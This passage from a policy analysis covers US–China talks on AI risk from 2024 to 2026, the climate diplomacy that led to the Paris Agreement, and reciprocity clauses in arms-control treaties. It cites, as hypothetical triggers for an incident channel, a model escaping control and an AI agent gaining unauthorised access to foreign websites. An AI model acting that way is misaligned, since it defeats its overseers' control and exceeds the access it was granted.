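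Presidents Biden and Xi reached a more definite result that November in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This probably required neither side to give up much, since neither had announced a plan to do otherwise.

The formal dialogue then seems to have lapsed. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman noted that the new Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the talks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of that meeting and their next one, in Washington in September. It is unclear how much of that improvement dates from May.

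Shortly before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. At the summit, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described much the same results but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It said the next round of the dialogue would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

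In a speech on 10 November at a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Bessent explained what the United States wanted from that meeting. The planned AI incident channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the two governments to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

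Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "we didn't get into the definition". At the White House the next day, he spoke of "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

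Also on 20 November, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in major military action. The Chinese accounts are vaguer. China's state news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the foreign ministry used similar language and mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Both governments have therefore endorsed human control in general, but only the American account includes the military rule.

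UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Neither government appears to have publicised a result by early December, if the round took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Political statements and legal duties

None of these results appears to be a ratified treaty.

| Result | Where the governments stated it | What they left open |
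|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting | How either could check the other |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' written statements | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Bessent's television interview | Which actions are "major", and how much involvement is enough |
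| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks to the press | The content of the guardrails |

A document does not need the title "treaty" to be binding. In 1978 the International Court of Justice accepted that a joint communiqué could bind two states if they meant it to, although it found that the communiqué in that case, between Greece and Turkey, did not. Even a spoken promise can create a duty, and in 1933 the court's predecessor held Norway to an assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat about Greenland. But in each case the judges looked for a definite commitment from one state to another. Two separate press statements about a plan to set up a channel are weak evidence of such a commitment, and an American minister's summary of a private conversation is even weaker evidence.

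Either government could therefore drop these understandings without giving notice or breaking a treaty. Third countries also have nothing to join yet. They would need a written text that sets out duties and includes a clause on accession, the procedure by which a state joins a treaty it did not sign. The United States and China have not published such a text.

### How far each government says it will go

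As Xi's visit to Washington ended in September, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI while America was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen, he said his opposition to "globalist" regulation extends to anything that would restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

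After the Shenzhen summit, however, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd 2026), reports both remarks. They are compatible, because Trump has ruled out control by an international body and any rule that slows American companies, but not a safety agreement with Xi. His position makes a bilateral start easier for him to accept than a multilateral conference. It also suggests that he would resist a cap on training, and that he might refuse to open even a modest agreement to other countries if that meant creating a global regulator.

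Bessent similarly told CNBC that the race for AI and the limits on its military use were "two very different" matters.

China's government shows no greater interest in slowing down. Its foreign ministry had already dismissed Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development, and its main complaint is about American export controls. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state-owned newspaper, accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. It called for dialogue and for competition within limits, but not for less development.

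The two governments also disagree about who else should take part. China wants the UN to have a central role. On 25 November it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting such a role in governing military AI, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. Camp and Bachman count the UN's role among the main differences between Washington and Beijing. The gap was narrower in 2024, when each government co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had drafted. Those resolutions were not legally binding, though, and the American government has changed since.

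So far, both governments have endorsed warning each other of incidents, talking about risks and keeping humans in control. None of this would require either country to train smaller models.

### States left out of the room

Other governments may refuse to join a text they had no part in writing, and they have some reason to expect being left out of the drafting. In July 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing sources, that the United States had thinned out the G20's agenda and was treating the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. A Beijing economist told the South China Morning Post that European states do not want to be outside discussions on governing AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

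This is a practical problem as well as a matter of pride. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, so a limit on compute would be much easier to enforce with Dutch help. But the Dutch foreign minister has insisted that export controls are his own country's decision, and he opposes an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. If Washington and Beijing agreed to control the supply of these machines, they would depend on the cooperation of a Dutch government that had not committed to the agreement.

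Supporters can reply that other countries could still change a text that the United States and China draft first. After the United States and the Soviet Union presented their drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states obtained an article requiring the parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament, which the original drafts had mentioned only in the preamble. Most countries eventually joined, but India considered the treaty discriminatory even with the changes and has never joined.

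The two powers could also compensate other states for joining. In the earlier three-state example, A and B would each gain 3 if C, the free rider, joined them, while C would lose 2, so any compensation worth more than 2 and less than 6 would leave all three better off. For AI, the compensation might be access to chips, models or safety research. It would not be enough for a state that expected to lose far more from restraint. In the version where C gives up 20 by restraining itself, it would need more than 17, and A and B would have at most 6 to offer.

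Reopening the text is also risky, because each change a third country obtains gives the United States or China a chance to reconsider. The two powers could reduce that risk by settling the limits on frontier AI development between themselves and leaving the budget, voting rules and membership benefits to the wider negotiation. Other states would then have substantive decisions to make but could not change the limits.

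### When the relationship sours

Other disputes between the two parties can disrupt a bilateral agreement. China has suspended talks with the United States over unrelated issues. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and halted arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it takes place within the two countries' trade talks, as China's commerce ministry said in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The trade truce, extended in September, runs only until 10 January 2027, though the leaders reportedly agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. Chips remain a source of friction. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against creating a "technological iron curtain" through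 export controls, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

The prospects for an agreement also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, before many arms control negotiations would finish.

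Talks on AI have continued despite some of these disputes. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons four months after China halted the arms control talks, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

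Agreements about accidents may be especially durable, since both sides need them most when relations are bad. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. That agreement outlasted the breakdown in relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. France and Britain later made similar agreements with Moscow, so the promise between two rivals did spread, though through separate deals rather than one open treaty.

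An AI channel would have to carry more sensitive information. A company's report of how its model escaped control, for example, could also reveal what the model can do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected what they shared.

This objection is a reason to open the agreement to other countries soon after the United States and China conclude it, because a president who withdrew would then be breaking a promise to allies as well as to China.

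### Terms too weak to extend

Two leaders who want to announce a success may settle for terms that change very little. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, farm exports, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike, a question Centrum.cz raises.

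Other countries would gain little by ratifying such a text, and it could do harm if governments treated it as proof that they had dealt with the problem. The Partial Test Ban Treaty had a somewhat similar effect. It ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which removed much of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

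Defenders of a modest start think small agreements make larger ones easier to reach. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA before the Shenzhen summit that she expected no breakthrough, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

The incident channel shows what that foundation might consist of. Triolo said each government would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents domestically, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A wider treaty would need the same reporting rules and definitions, so the United States and China's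 earlier work on them would not be wasted.

Some of the domestic measures are taking shape in the United States. Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed that by the end of 2026 they would hire outside auditors and announce controls meant to ensure that their models do not enter digital systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Triolo had such incidents in mind, but a company's internal controls do not by themselves ensure that Washington, let alone Beijing, learns when something has gone wrong.

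It is much less clear that warnings would lead to limits. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to make concessions. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but still told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." The diplomacy since 2024 supports both men's caution. In two and a half years, the governments have moved from talking about risks to planning a hotline, and neither has offered to restrict its own frontier developers.

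The United States and China could still write a first agreement that made later steps easier. It could define an incident, name the offices that would send and receive warnings, and set a date to review whether they had done so. An accession clause with its own deadline, perhaps two years after the agreement took effect, would let other states join the warning system without waiting for the two countries to agree on training limits.

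## United States–China climate diplomacy, from the Byrd-Hagel Resolution to joint ratification of the Paris Agreement

The United States and China have tried coordinating with each other before a wider agreement once already, on climate change. After a long deadlock over whether the United States would accept limits that did not also apply to China, the two countries announced parallel pledges in November 2014 to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Almost every government adopted the Paris Agreement a year later, and the two countries joined it on the same day in September 2016. It took effect two months later. The United States has now left the agreement twice, so the cooperation has not lasted.

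### The Senate's two conditions

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the US Senate approved in 1992, set no binding limits on emissions. In 1995 its parties agreed to negotiate limits for the industrialised countries listed in its Annex I, with no new commitments for the other 129 countries, which included China, India and Brazil. These talks led to the Kyoto Protocol.

On 25 July 1997, about four months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate stated its terms in the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, which takes its name from the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). Under the resolution's text, in the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign any climate agreement that:

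- set new limits for the Annex I countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period; or
- would seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution's first condition made American consent depend on what developing countries promised. A promise to slow the growth of emissions by a certain date could have counted as a commitment to "limit" them, so the condition did not require equal cuts. The resolution also left room to argue about how many developing countries had to take part. President Clinton asked for "meaningful participation" by "key" ones. Some senators thought his proposal for Kyoto complied, but another read the condition aloud and insisted that the Senate would not support any treaty that failed to meet it, as the Congressional Record shows.

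The Byrd-Hagel Resolution was not legally binding, but Clinton needed the support of senators who had voted for it, because ratifying a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

Three months earlier, the same Senate had refused to make American membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on China's. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the chemical weapons treaty banned the same things for every party, whereas Kyoto would leave China's emissions unlimited even if China ratified.

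The negotiators at Kyoto gave developing countries no targets. Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Biniaz (2019), the State Department's lead climate lawyer from 1989 to 2017, writes in *The Paris Agreement* that Bush cited the standard in the Senate's resolution. Stern (2018), in *The Paris Agreement and Its Future*, attributes Kyoto's failure in the United States mostly to the exemption for China and other large emerging economies, which he calls "politically toxic". Stern worked on the Kyoto talks for Clinton and later led President Obama's climate negotiators.

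### How Russia gained a veto over Kyoto

Kyoto could still take effect without the United States. Its entry-into-force clause, reproduced in the UN Treaty Collection, required ratification by at least 55 parties, including Annex I countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. One country could block the treaty only if it had produced more than 45 per cent of those emissions, and the United States, the largest emitter, had produced 36.1 per cent.

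The American refusal left the other industrialised countries with 63.9 per cent, only 8.9 points above the threshold. Without Russia's 17.4 per cent, they held 46.5 per cent and could not bring the protocol into force.

| Industrialised countries that ratify | Share of the group's 1990 emissions | Enough for entry into force? |
|---|---|---|
| All except Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| All except the United States | 63.9% | Yes |
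| All except the United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, narrowly |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

Russia gained a veto over the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force when the United States rejected the treaty, more than three years after negotiators had settled the text. The entry-into-force clause did not mention Russia by name. The choice of 1990 as the base year also strengthened Russia's position, because the clause still counted its 1990 emissions even though they had since fallen by about a third with the collapse of Soviet industry.

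Iceland met the first condition in May 2002 by becoming the 55th state to ratify, according to Akarinohon's *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. China ratified that August, which raised the number of parties but not the share of emissions, because China was not in Annex I. The protocol then needed Russia's ratification to enter into force.

Russia used its position more than once. At Marrakesh in November 2001, it persuaded the other parties to nearly double the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In 2004, it reached a deal with the European Union on joining the World Trade Organization. The EU had complained that cheap gas subsidized Russian industry, but it settled for a gradual rise in Russia's domestic gas prices.

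Unlike the trade terms, the forest credits loosened Russia's own emissions limit. That limit was already generous, since Russia only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level and could sell the allowances it did not need. The American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer, which gave Moscow a reason to seek other benefits.

Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and Kyoto took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005. The percentage rule had let the treaty survive its largest emitter's refusal to ratify, but it also delayed the treaty by more than two years and let Russia win concessions in return for ratifying. Stern thinks Kyoto could never have worked with neither the United States nor the developing countries bound to limit emissions.

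### Failure at Copenhagen

In 2007 governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement that would cover everyone, and to finish it in Copenhagen in December 2009.

American and Chinese contacts had tried to reach an understanding before Copenhagen. The Taipei Times (2009) reported that senior Republicans and Democrats travelled to China for secret talks on joint climate action during the last months of the Bush administration. One participant, John Holdren, became Obama's science adviser. The talks produced a draft memorandum in March 2009, which those involved hoped would lead to an accord by the autumn. The two sides had still not signed it in May, and their governments arrived in Copenhagen without a bilateral deal on emissions.

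The conference nearly collapsed over how far to keep what Stern calls the "firewall" between developed countries, which had binding duties, and developing ones, which did not. In the last hours, Obama walked in on a meeting between the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, and several other leaders. Obama and Wen agreed on a compromise about how countries would open their climate records to others. China's climate minister, Xie Zhenhua, protested loudly in front of both men, and when Obama asked what Xie was saying, Wen replied, "Not important," according to the extract from Stern's memoir in EPIC's *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement*.

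The result was the three-page Copenhagen Accord. Under it, countries would choose their own legally non-binding emissions targets and report on their progress. More than 80 countries eventually put forward targets, including the United States and China. But many delegations objected to the accord's content and complained that a small group of leaders had written it, and the conference took note of the text without adopting it.

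### The joint announcement of 2014

In February 2014, Stern telephoned Xie to ask whether their governments might make a joint statement on climate. Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* describes the nine months of mostly secret talks that followed. John Podesta, Obama's main climate adviser, thought the 2015 Paris conference would probably fail unless China cooperated. China was the largest emitter, and other developing countries tended to follow its lead.

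Secretary of State John Kerry raised the idea in Beijing that month, and Obama wrote to Xi in March. When the two presidents met in The Hague later that month, Xi was noncommittal, American officials told The Irrawaddy. China held rich countries responsible for most of climate change and wanted the United States to act first. Congress was not going to pass a climate law, so Obama had to rely on regulation. In June the Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules to cut carbon pollution from power plants by 30 per cent by 2030, which gave American negotiators a domestic measure to cite.

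Obama sent Xi a second letter in September. Later that month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli brought him Xi's agreement to announce a deal in Beijing in November. China proposed figures only in the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030, but the Chinese replied that the Communist Party's Standing Committee had already approved 2030 as the date.

The two sides were still arguing over the text in the final days. China agreed to publish an internal goal for clean energy and to try to peak its carbon dioxide emissions early. The United States accepted wording that preserved a distinction between developed and developing countries.

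The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), dated 12 November, contained these pledges:

- The United States "intends" to cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and to try for 28 per cent.
- China "intends" its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to raise the share of its energy that does not come from fossil fuels to around 20 per cent by the same year.

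China had never before given a date by which its total emissions would stop rising. Byrd and Hagel had mainly objected that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and an American president could now answer them by pointing to a Chinese pledge made on the same day as the American one. The announcement did not strictly pass the Senate's test. The first condition did not apply because the announcement mandated nothing for either country, and the two countries' target dates were five years apart.

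The columnist Charles Krauthammer thought the deal absurdly one-sided because China's emissions could keep growing for 16 years. Mitch McConnell, who had co-sponsored the Byrd-Hagel Resolution and was about to become Senate majority leader, called it an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). So a Chinese pledge was not enough for some of the resolution's supporters, either because they thought it too weak or because they opposed any limits on American emissions.

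### Writing an agreement that could bypass the Senate

The Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, requires each party to submit an emissions target, replace it every five years, report its emissions and let experts review its progress. But each party chooses its own target, and missing the target does not breach the agreement.

This design let Obama join through an executive agreement, which a president can make without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Biniaz explains that Obama relied on his own constitutional powers, the climate convention the Senate had already approved and existing legislation. Before the Paris conference, his officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they planned to proceed this way if the targets were not binding. On the final day of the conference, the American delegation found that the text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with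 economy-wide cuts, which would have made the cuts binding. It would not accept the agreement until the word became "should".

Some Republicans argued that Obama should have sent the agreement to the Senate anyway. Biniaz, who helped negotiate the agreement and so is not neutral, dismisses this as "not a close case" legally. She also points out that the Senate never voted to assert a role in approving it. Hagel told a House hearing in 2019 that he had supported Paris because it met his resolution's requirements.

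The idea of self-chosen targets was older than Obama's presidency. The Bush administration had wanted something similar in 2008, and Australia proposed a version in 2009. Bunk describes declassified strategy records showing that American officials wanted every country to submit a proposal while the United States avoided mandatory cuts.

Other governments gave up a good deal to make this possible. The European Union and many small island states had wanted binding targets, and several large developing countries would have preferred to keep the old division. Stern writes that many countries "swallowed hard" to accept provisions they thought necessary to bring the United States in. These governments made their concessions in the agreement itself, weakening its terms for everyone, rather than giving the United States a separate concession as the EU in effect gave Russia in 2004.

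### Hangzhou and the race to 55 per cent

The Paris Agreement kept Kyoto's two numerical thresholds for entry into force but changed what the second one measured. Under Article 21, reproduced in Lewik's *Total global greenhouse gas emissions*, the agreement needed 55 parties that accounted for at least 55 per cent of total global greenhouse gas emissions. The calculation now included China's emissions and used each country's latest reported figures instead of those for 1990.

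On these figures, China had about 20 per cent of global emissions and the United States about 18, which together fell short of the 45 per cent needed to block the agreement. If both had stayed out, however, the remaining countries would have held about 62 per cent, and Russia, with about 7.5 per cent, could again have kept the agreement from entering into force by itself.

On 3 September 2016, the day before a G20 summit in Hangzhou, Xi and Obama handed the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, their instruments for joining the Paris Agreement, one after the other. Their two countries accounted for nearly 38 per cent of global emissions, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2016). The 24 countries that had already joined accounted for about 1 per cent.

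| Date in 2016 | Countries that had joined | Share of global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3 September | 24 | About 1% |
| 3 September: China and the United States | 26 | 39% |
| 21 September: 31 countries join at a UN event | 60 | Almost 48% |
| 2 October: India | 62 | About 52% |
| 5 October: the EU, seven of its members, Canada and others | More than 70 | Almost 57% |

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after its adoption. Stern, whose side did much of the lobbying, says this was two or three times faster than any expert could have predicted.

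The joint deposit probably did much to speed up the agreement's entry into force. Once the two largest emitters had joined, other governments could see that the agreement would soon take effect and that latecomers might miss the first meeting of its parties, in Marrakesh that November. The EU had planned to wait for every member state to finish its own procedures, but it dropped that plan in September to avoid being left behind.

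The American presidential election on 8 November 2016 was another reason to hurry, since Donald Trump had promised to "cancel" the agreement. Under Article 28, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice at the earliest. The agreement entered into force four days before the vote, so the United States could not leave before 4 November 2020.

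### Two exits from Paris and one from the convention

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He gave formal notice on the first day the agreement allowed, and the exit took effect on 4 November 2020. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later.

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025. The three-year bar on giving notice had expired, so the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the UN received the notice, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only other countries outside the agreement, and none of them ever joined. No other country has ever withdrawn, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate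 agreement*.

The United States is also leaving the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. In January 2026 the White House announced that it would quit 66 international bodies and agreements, including the convention, saying they no longer served American interests. The withdrawal is due to take effect on 27 February 2027 and will make the United States the first country to leave the convention, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*.

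Leaving the convention could make another return to the Paris Agreement slower than Biden's. Only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of 18 House members who travelled to the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026, expected the United States to resume a leading role only under a Democratic administration from 2029.

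China has not followed the United States out of any of these agreements.

| American step | What China did |
|---|---|
| Rejected Kyoto, 2001 | Ratified it in 2002, with no target to meet |
| Left Paris, announced 2017 and effective 2020 | Said it would stay; in September 2020 promised carbon neutrality before 2060 |
| Rejoined Paris, February 2021 | Issued joint climate statements with the United States that April and November |
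| Left Paris again, ordered 2025 and effective 2026 | In September 2025 promised to cut emissions to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035 |
| Began leaving the convention, 2026 | Said cooperation would continue without the absent countries |

In June 2026, China's environment minister told a meeting of governments in Brussels that the process "will not stop, or even slow down" because some countries were absent, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026).

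This steadiness is evidence against the assumption that China restrains itself only when the United States does, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because staying in the agreement required little that the Chinese government did not want for its own reasons. Cutting coal use also reduces the air pollution that had angered Chinese city dwellers, and Chinese companies sell much of the world's solar equipment and many of its batteries. China has also kept building coal-fired power stations.

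Bilateral cooperation proved more fragile than China's membership in the Paris Agreement. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled military dialogues over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. It resumed the climate talks that November, and it remained a party to the agreement throughout.

### How much the bilateral deal caused

In a joint document issued at Hangzhou, the United States and China called their leadership "a major contributor" to the Paris Agreement (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2016).

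The failure at Copenhagen gives some support to that claim. The 2009 accord already had self-chosen, non-binding targets, and many governments rejected it. *Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, an academic study of the deal's origins, finds that the agreement they celebrated six years later had the same core features. Weak targets were therefore not enough to win everyone over. One change by 2015 was that the United States and China had stopped fighting over the division between developed and developing countries.

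The wording of the agreement shows their influence more directly. The joint announcement took the convention's old principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances". Circumstances can change, so the new phrase implied that a country's duties might grow as it became richer. Negotiators used the phrase in Lima a month later and then in the Paris Agreement. iNFOnews' *Kerry and Xie exit roles that defined generation of climate action* also identifies the Lima talks as when the deal's importance became evident.

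But other things had also changed since 2009. Governments spent four years preparing for Paris, the French hosts avoided having a few leaders write the text at the last minute, and solar power had become much cheaper. No one can say with confidence that Paris would have failed without the bilateral deal.

The case that the Paris Agreement would have failed with binding targets is stronger. Stern considers such targets "not doable" because the United States and many other countries would have refused them. The 2014 announcement was also voluntary, and it required less new action than it appeared to. The American target combined cuts expected under existing law with further steps Obama might take on his own authority, and China had already adopted its 20 per cent goal internally. Non-binding targets probably made American participation possible, while the agreement with China made it easier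 to defend at home and brought other countries in faster.

Stern defends the bargain by arguing that countries set lower targets when they fear punishment for missing them, and that concern for their reputation would push them to do more over time. The results so far are mixed. Every other party has stayed, but the UN estimated in early 2026 that current policies would lead to 2.8 degrees of warming by the end of the century, far above the agreement's goal of well below 2 degrees. A UN report that October found that the outlook was worsening, largely because the United States had abandoned its climate efforts, according to Arab News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

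The American exits also suggest that meeting a holdout's stated condition may not secure its participation for long. In 2017 Trump complained that Paris let China increase its emissions for years, a complaint close to the Senate's in 1997. Yet the resolution seems to have played no part in his administration's review of the agreement, according to Biniaz's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*. Since targets were voluntary, Trump could have replaced Obama's with a weaker one and stayed in. Biniaz warned in 2019 that other governments, having accepted so much of what Washington asked for, might hesitate to accommodate it in negotiations on other subjects.

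## Arms-control obligations made conditional on a rival's conduct

For almost a century before the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, governments had made their obligations under arms-control treaties and the laws of war depend on other states' conduct. One such condition helped bring Ukraine into the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, and another kept a treaty between the United States and Russia from ever taking effect.

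A government can write a condition into the treaty if the other negotiators agree, or impose one alone. Its parliament may approve the treaty but tell the executive to withhold the instrument of ratification until a rival has acted. The government may also ratify with a reciprocity reservation, under which it is bound only toward certain countries, usually the other parties, or only as long as an enemy follows the same rules.

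### What a reciprocity reservation does

Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes reservations reciprocal. Suppose a treaty bans poison gas, and Britain joins with a reservation freeing it to use gas against any state that uses gas first. Italy and Sweden join without reservations. Italy may then use gas against Britain if Britain uses it first, but the ban between Italy and Sweden stays absolute. Villiger (2009) explains in *Article 21* that a reservation does not change what the other parties owe each other.

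Sweden could object to Britain's reservation. Unless Sweden also refused to have the treaty in force between the two countries, the terms covered by the reservation would not apply between them to the extent of the reservation. When a reservation only releases a state from a duty, such an objection has much the same effect as accepting the reservation.

These pairwise arrangements suit a promise that a state can keep towards one country and break towards another. Britain could use gas against Italian troops while still keeping its promise not to use it against Swedish ones. They work less well for limits on what a state builds. If Italy's conduct released Britain from a limit on battleship size, any larger ship Britain built would affect every other party too. A cap on AI training would have the same problem.

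An arms-control obligation can depend on whether a rival has joined the treaty or on how the rival behaves. Membership is easy to check, because the depositary records who has joined, but a rival can join and then cheat. A condition based on behaviour can cover cheating as well as the conduct of a rival that never joined, but somebody has to find out what the rival is doing and decide whether it triggers the condition.

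Even without a reservation, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets parties suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach, though they normally have to notify the other parties and wait three months. Article 60 does not cover a rival outside the treaty, because that rival has no obligations to breach.

### The Hague rules and the smallest belligerent

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed on rules for land warfare, including the treatment of prisoners and occupied territory. Under Article 2 of their convention, reproduced in the Legal Tools Database, the rules applied only in wars between parties and lapsed once a non-party joined either side. The 1907 version kept this condition, known as a general participation clause. Its rules applied "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention", according to the text in University of Michigan Law School's *Hague Convention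 IV*.

The clause meant that no army would have to fight under rules that one of its enemies was free to ignore. But even a minor belligerent outside the convention could trigger it. Serbia signed the 1907 convention but never ratified it, and was at war from the first day of the First World War. Read literally, the clause therefore prevented the 1907 rules from ever applying between Germany and France, although both had ratified them. Lawyers could still rely on custom and on the 1899 convention, which Serbia had ratified, but the 1907 convention had failed in the first general war after its adoption.

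Governments moved away from the idea in 1929, when a new convention on prisoners of war kept its rules in force among the belligerents that had joined, even if others had not. Defendants at Nuremberg still invoked the old clause, arguing that the 1907 convention had not bound Germany because several of its enemies were not parties. The tribunal held that all civilised nations recognised the rules by 1939 and that Germany therefore had to obey them as custom, so it did not rule on the defendants' argument.

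### The Geneva Protocol as a ban on first use

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. France ratified it in 1926 with a two-part reservation that many other states copied. France would observe the protocol only towards other parties, and would stop observing it towards any enemy "whose armed forces or whose allies' armed forces fail to comply", in the standard wording quoted in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925* lists the same two conditions for the Soviet Union, which ratified in 1928, and Britain, which ratified in 1930.

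The first part added little, since the protocol's text already binds the parties only "as between themselves". The second part turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. It was also broad, because one gas attack by a minor ally could free the other side to use gas against that ally's partners.

The People's Republic of China recognised the Geneva Protocol in 1952 and promised to observe it on condition that all the other parties did so. The United States ratified it in 1975 with a narrower reservation, which allowed retaliation with chemical weapons but not with biological ones.

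The history of the ban suggests that an enemy's ability to retaliate mattered more than its legal right to do so. Italy and Japan both used gas against countries that could not respond in kind. Italy had joined without a reservation, and it defended its use of mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 as a reprisal for atrocities against Italian prisoners. Japan had signed but not ratified when it used gas in China.

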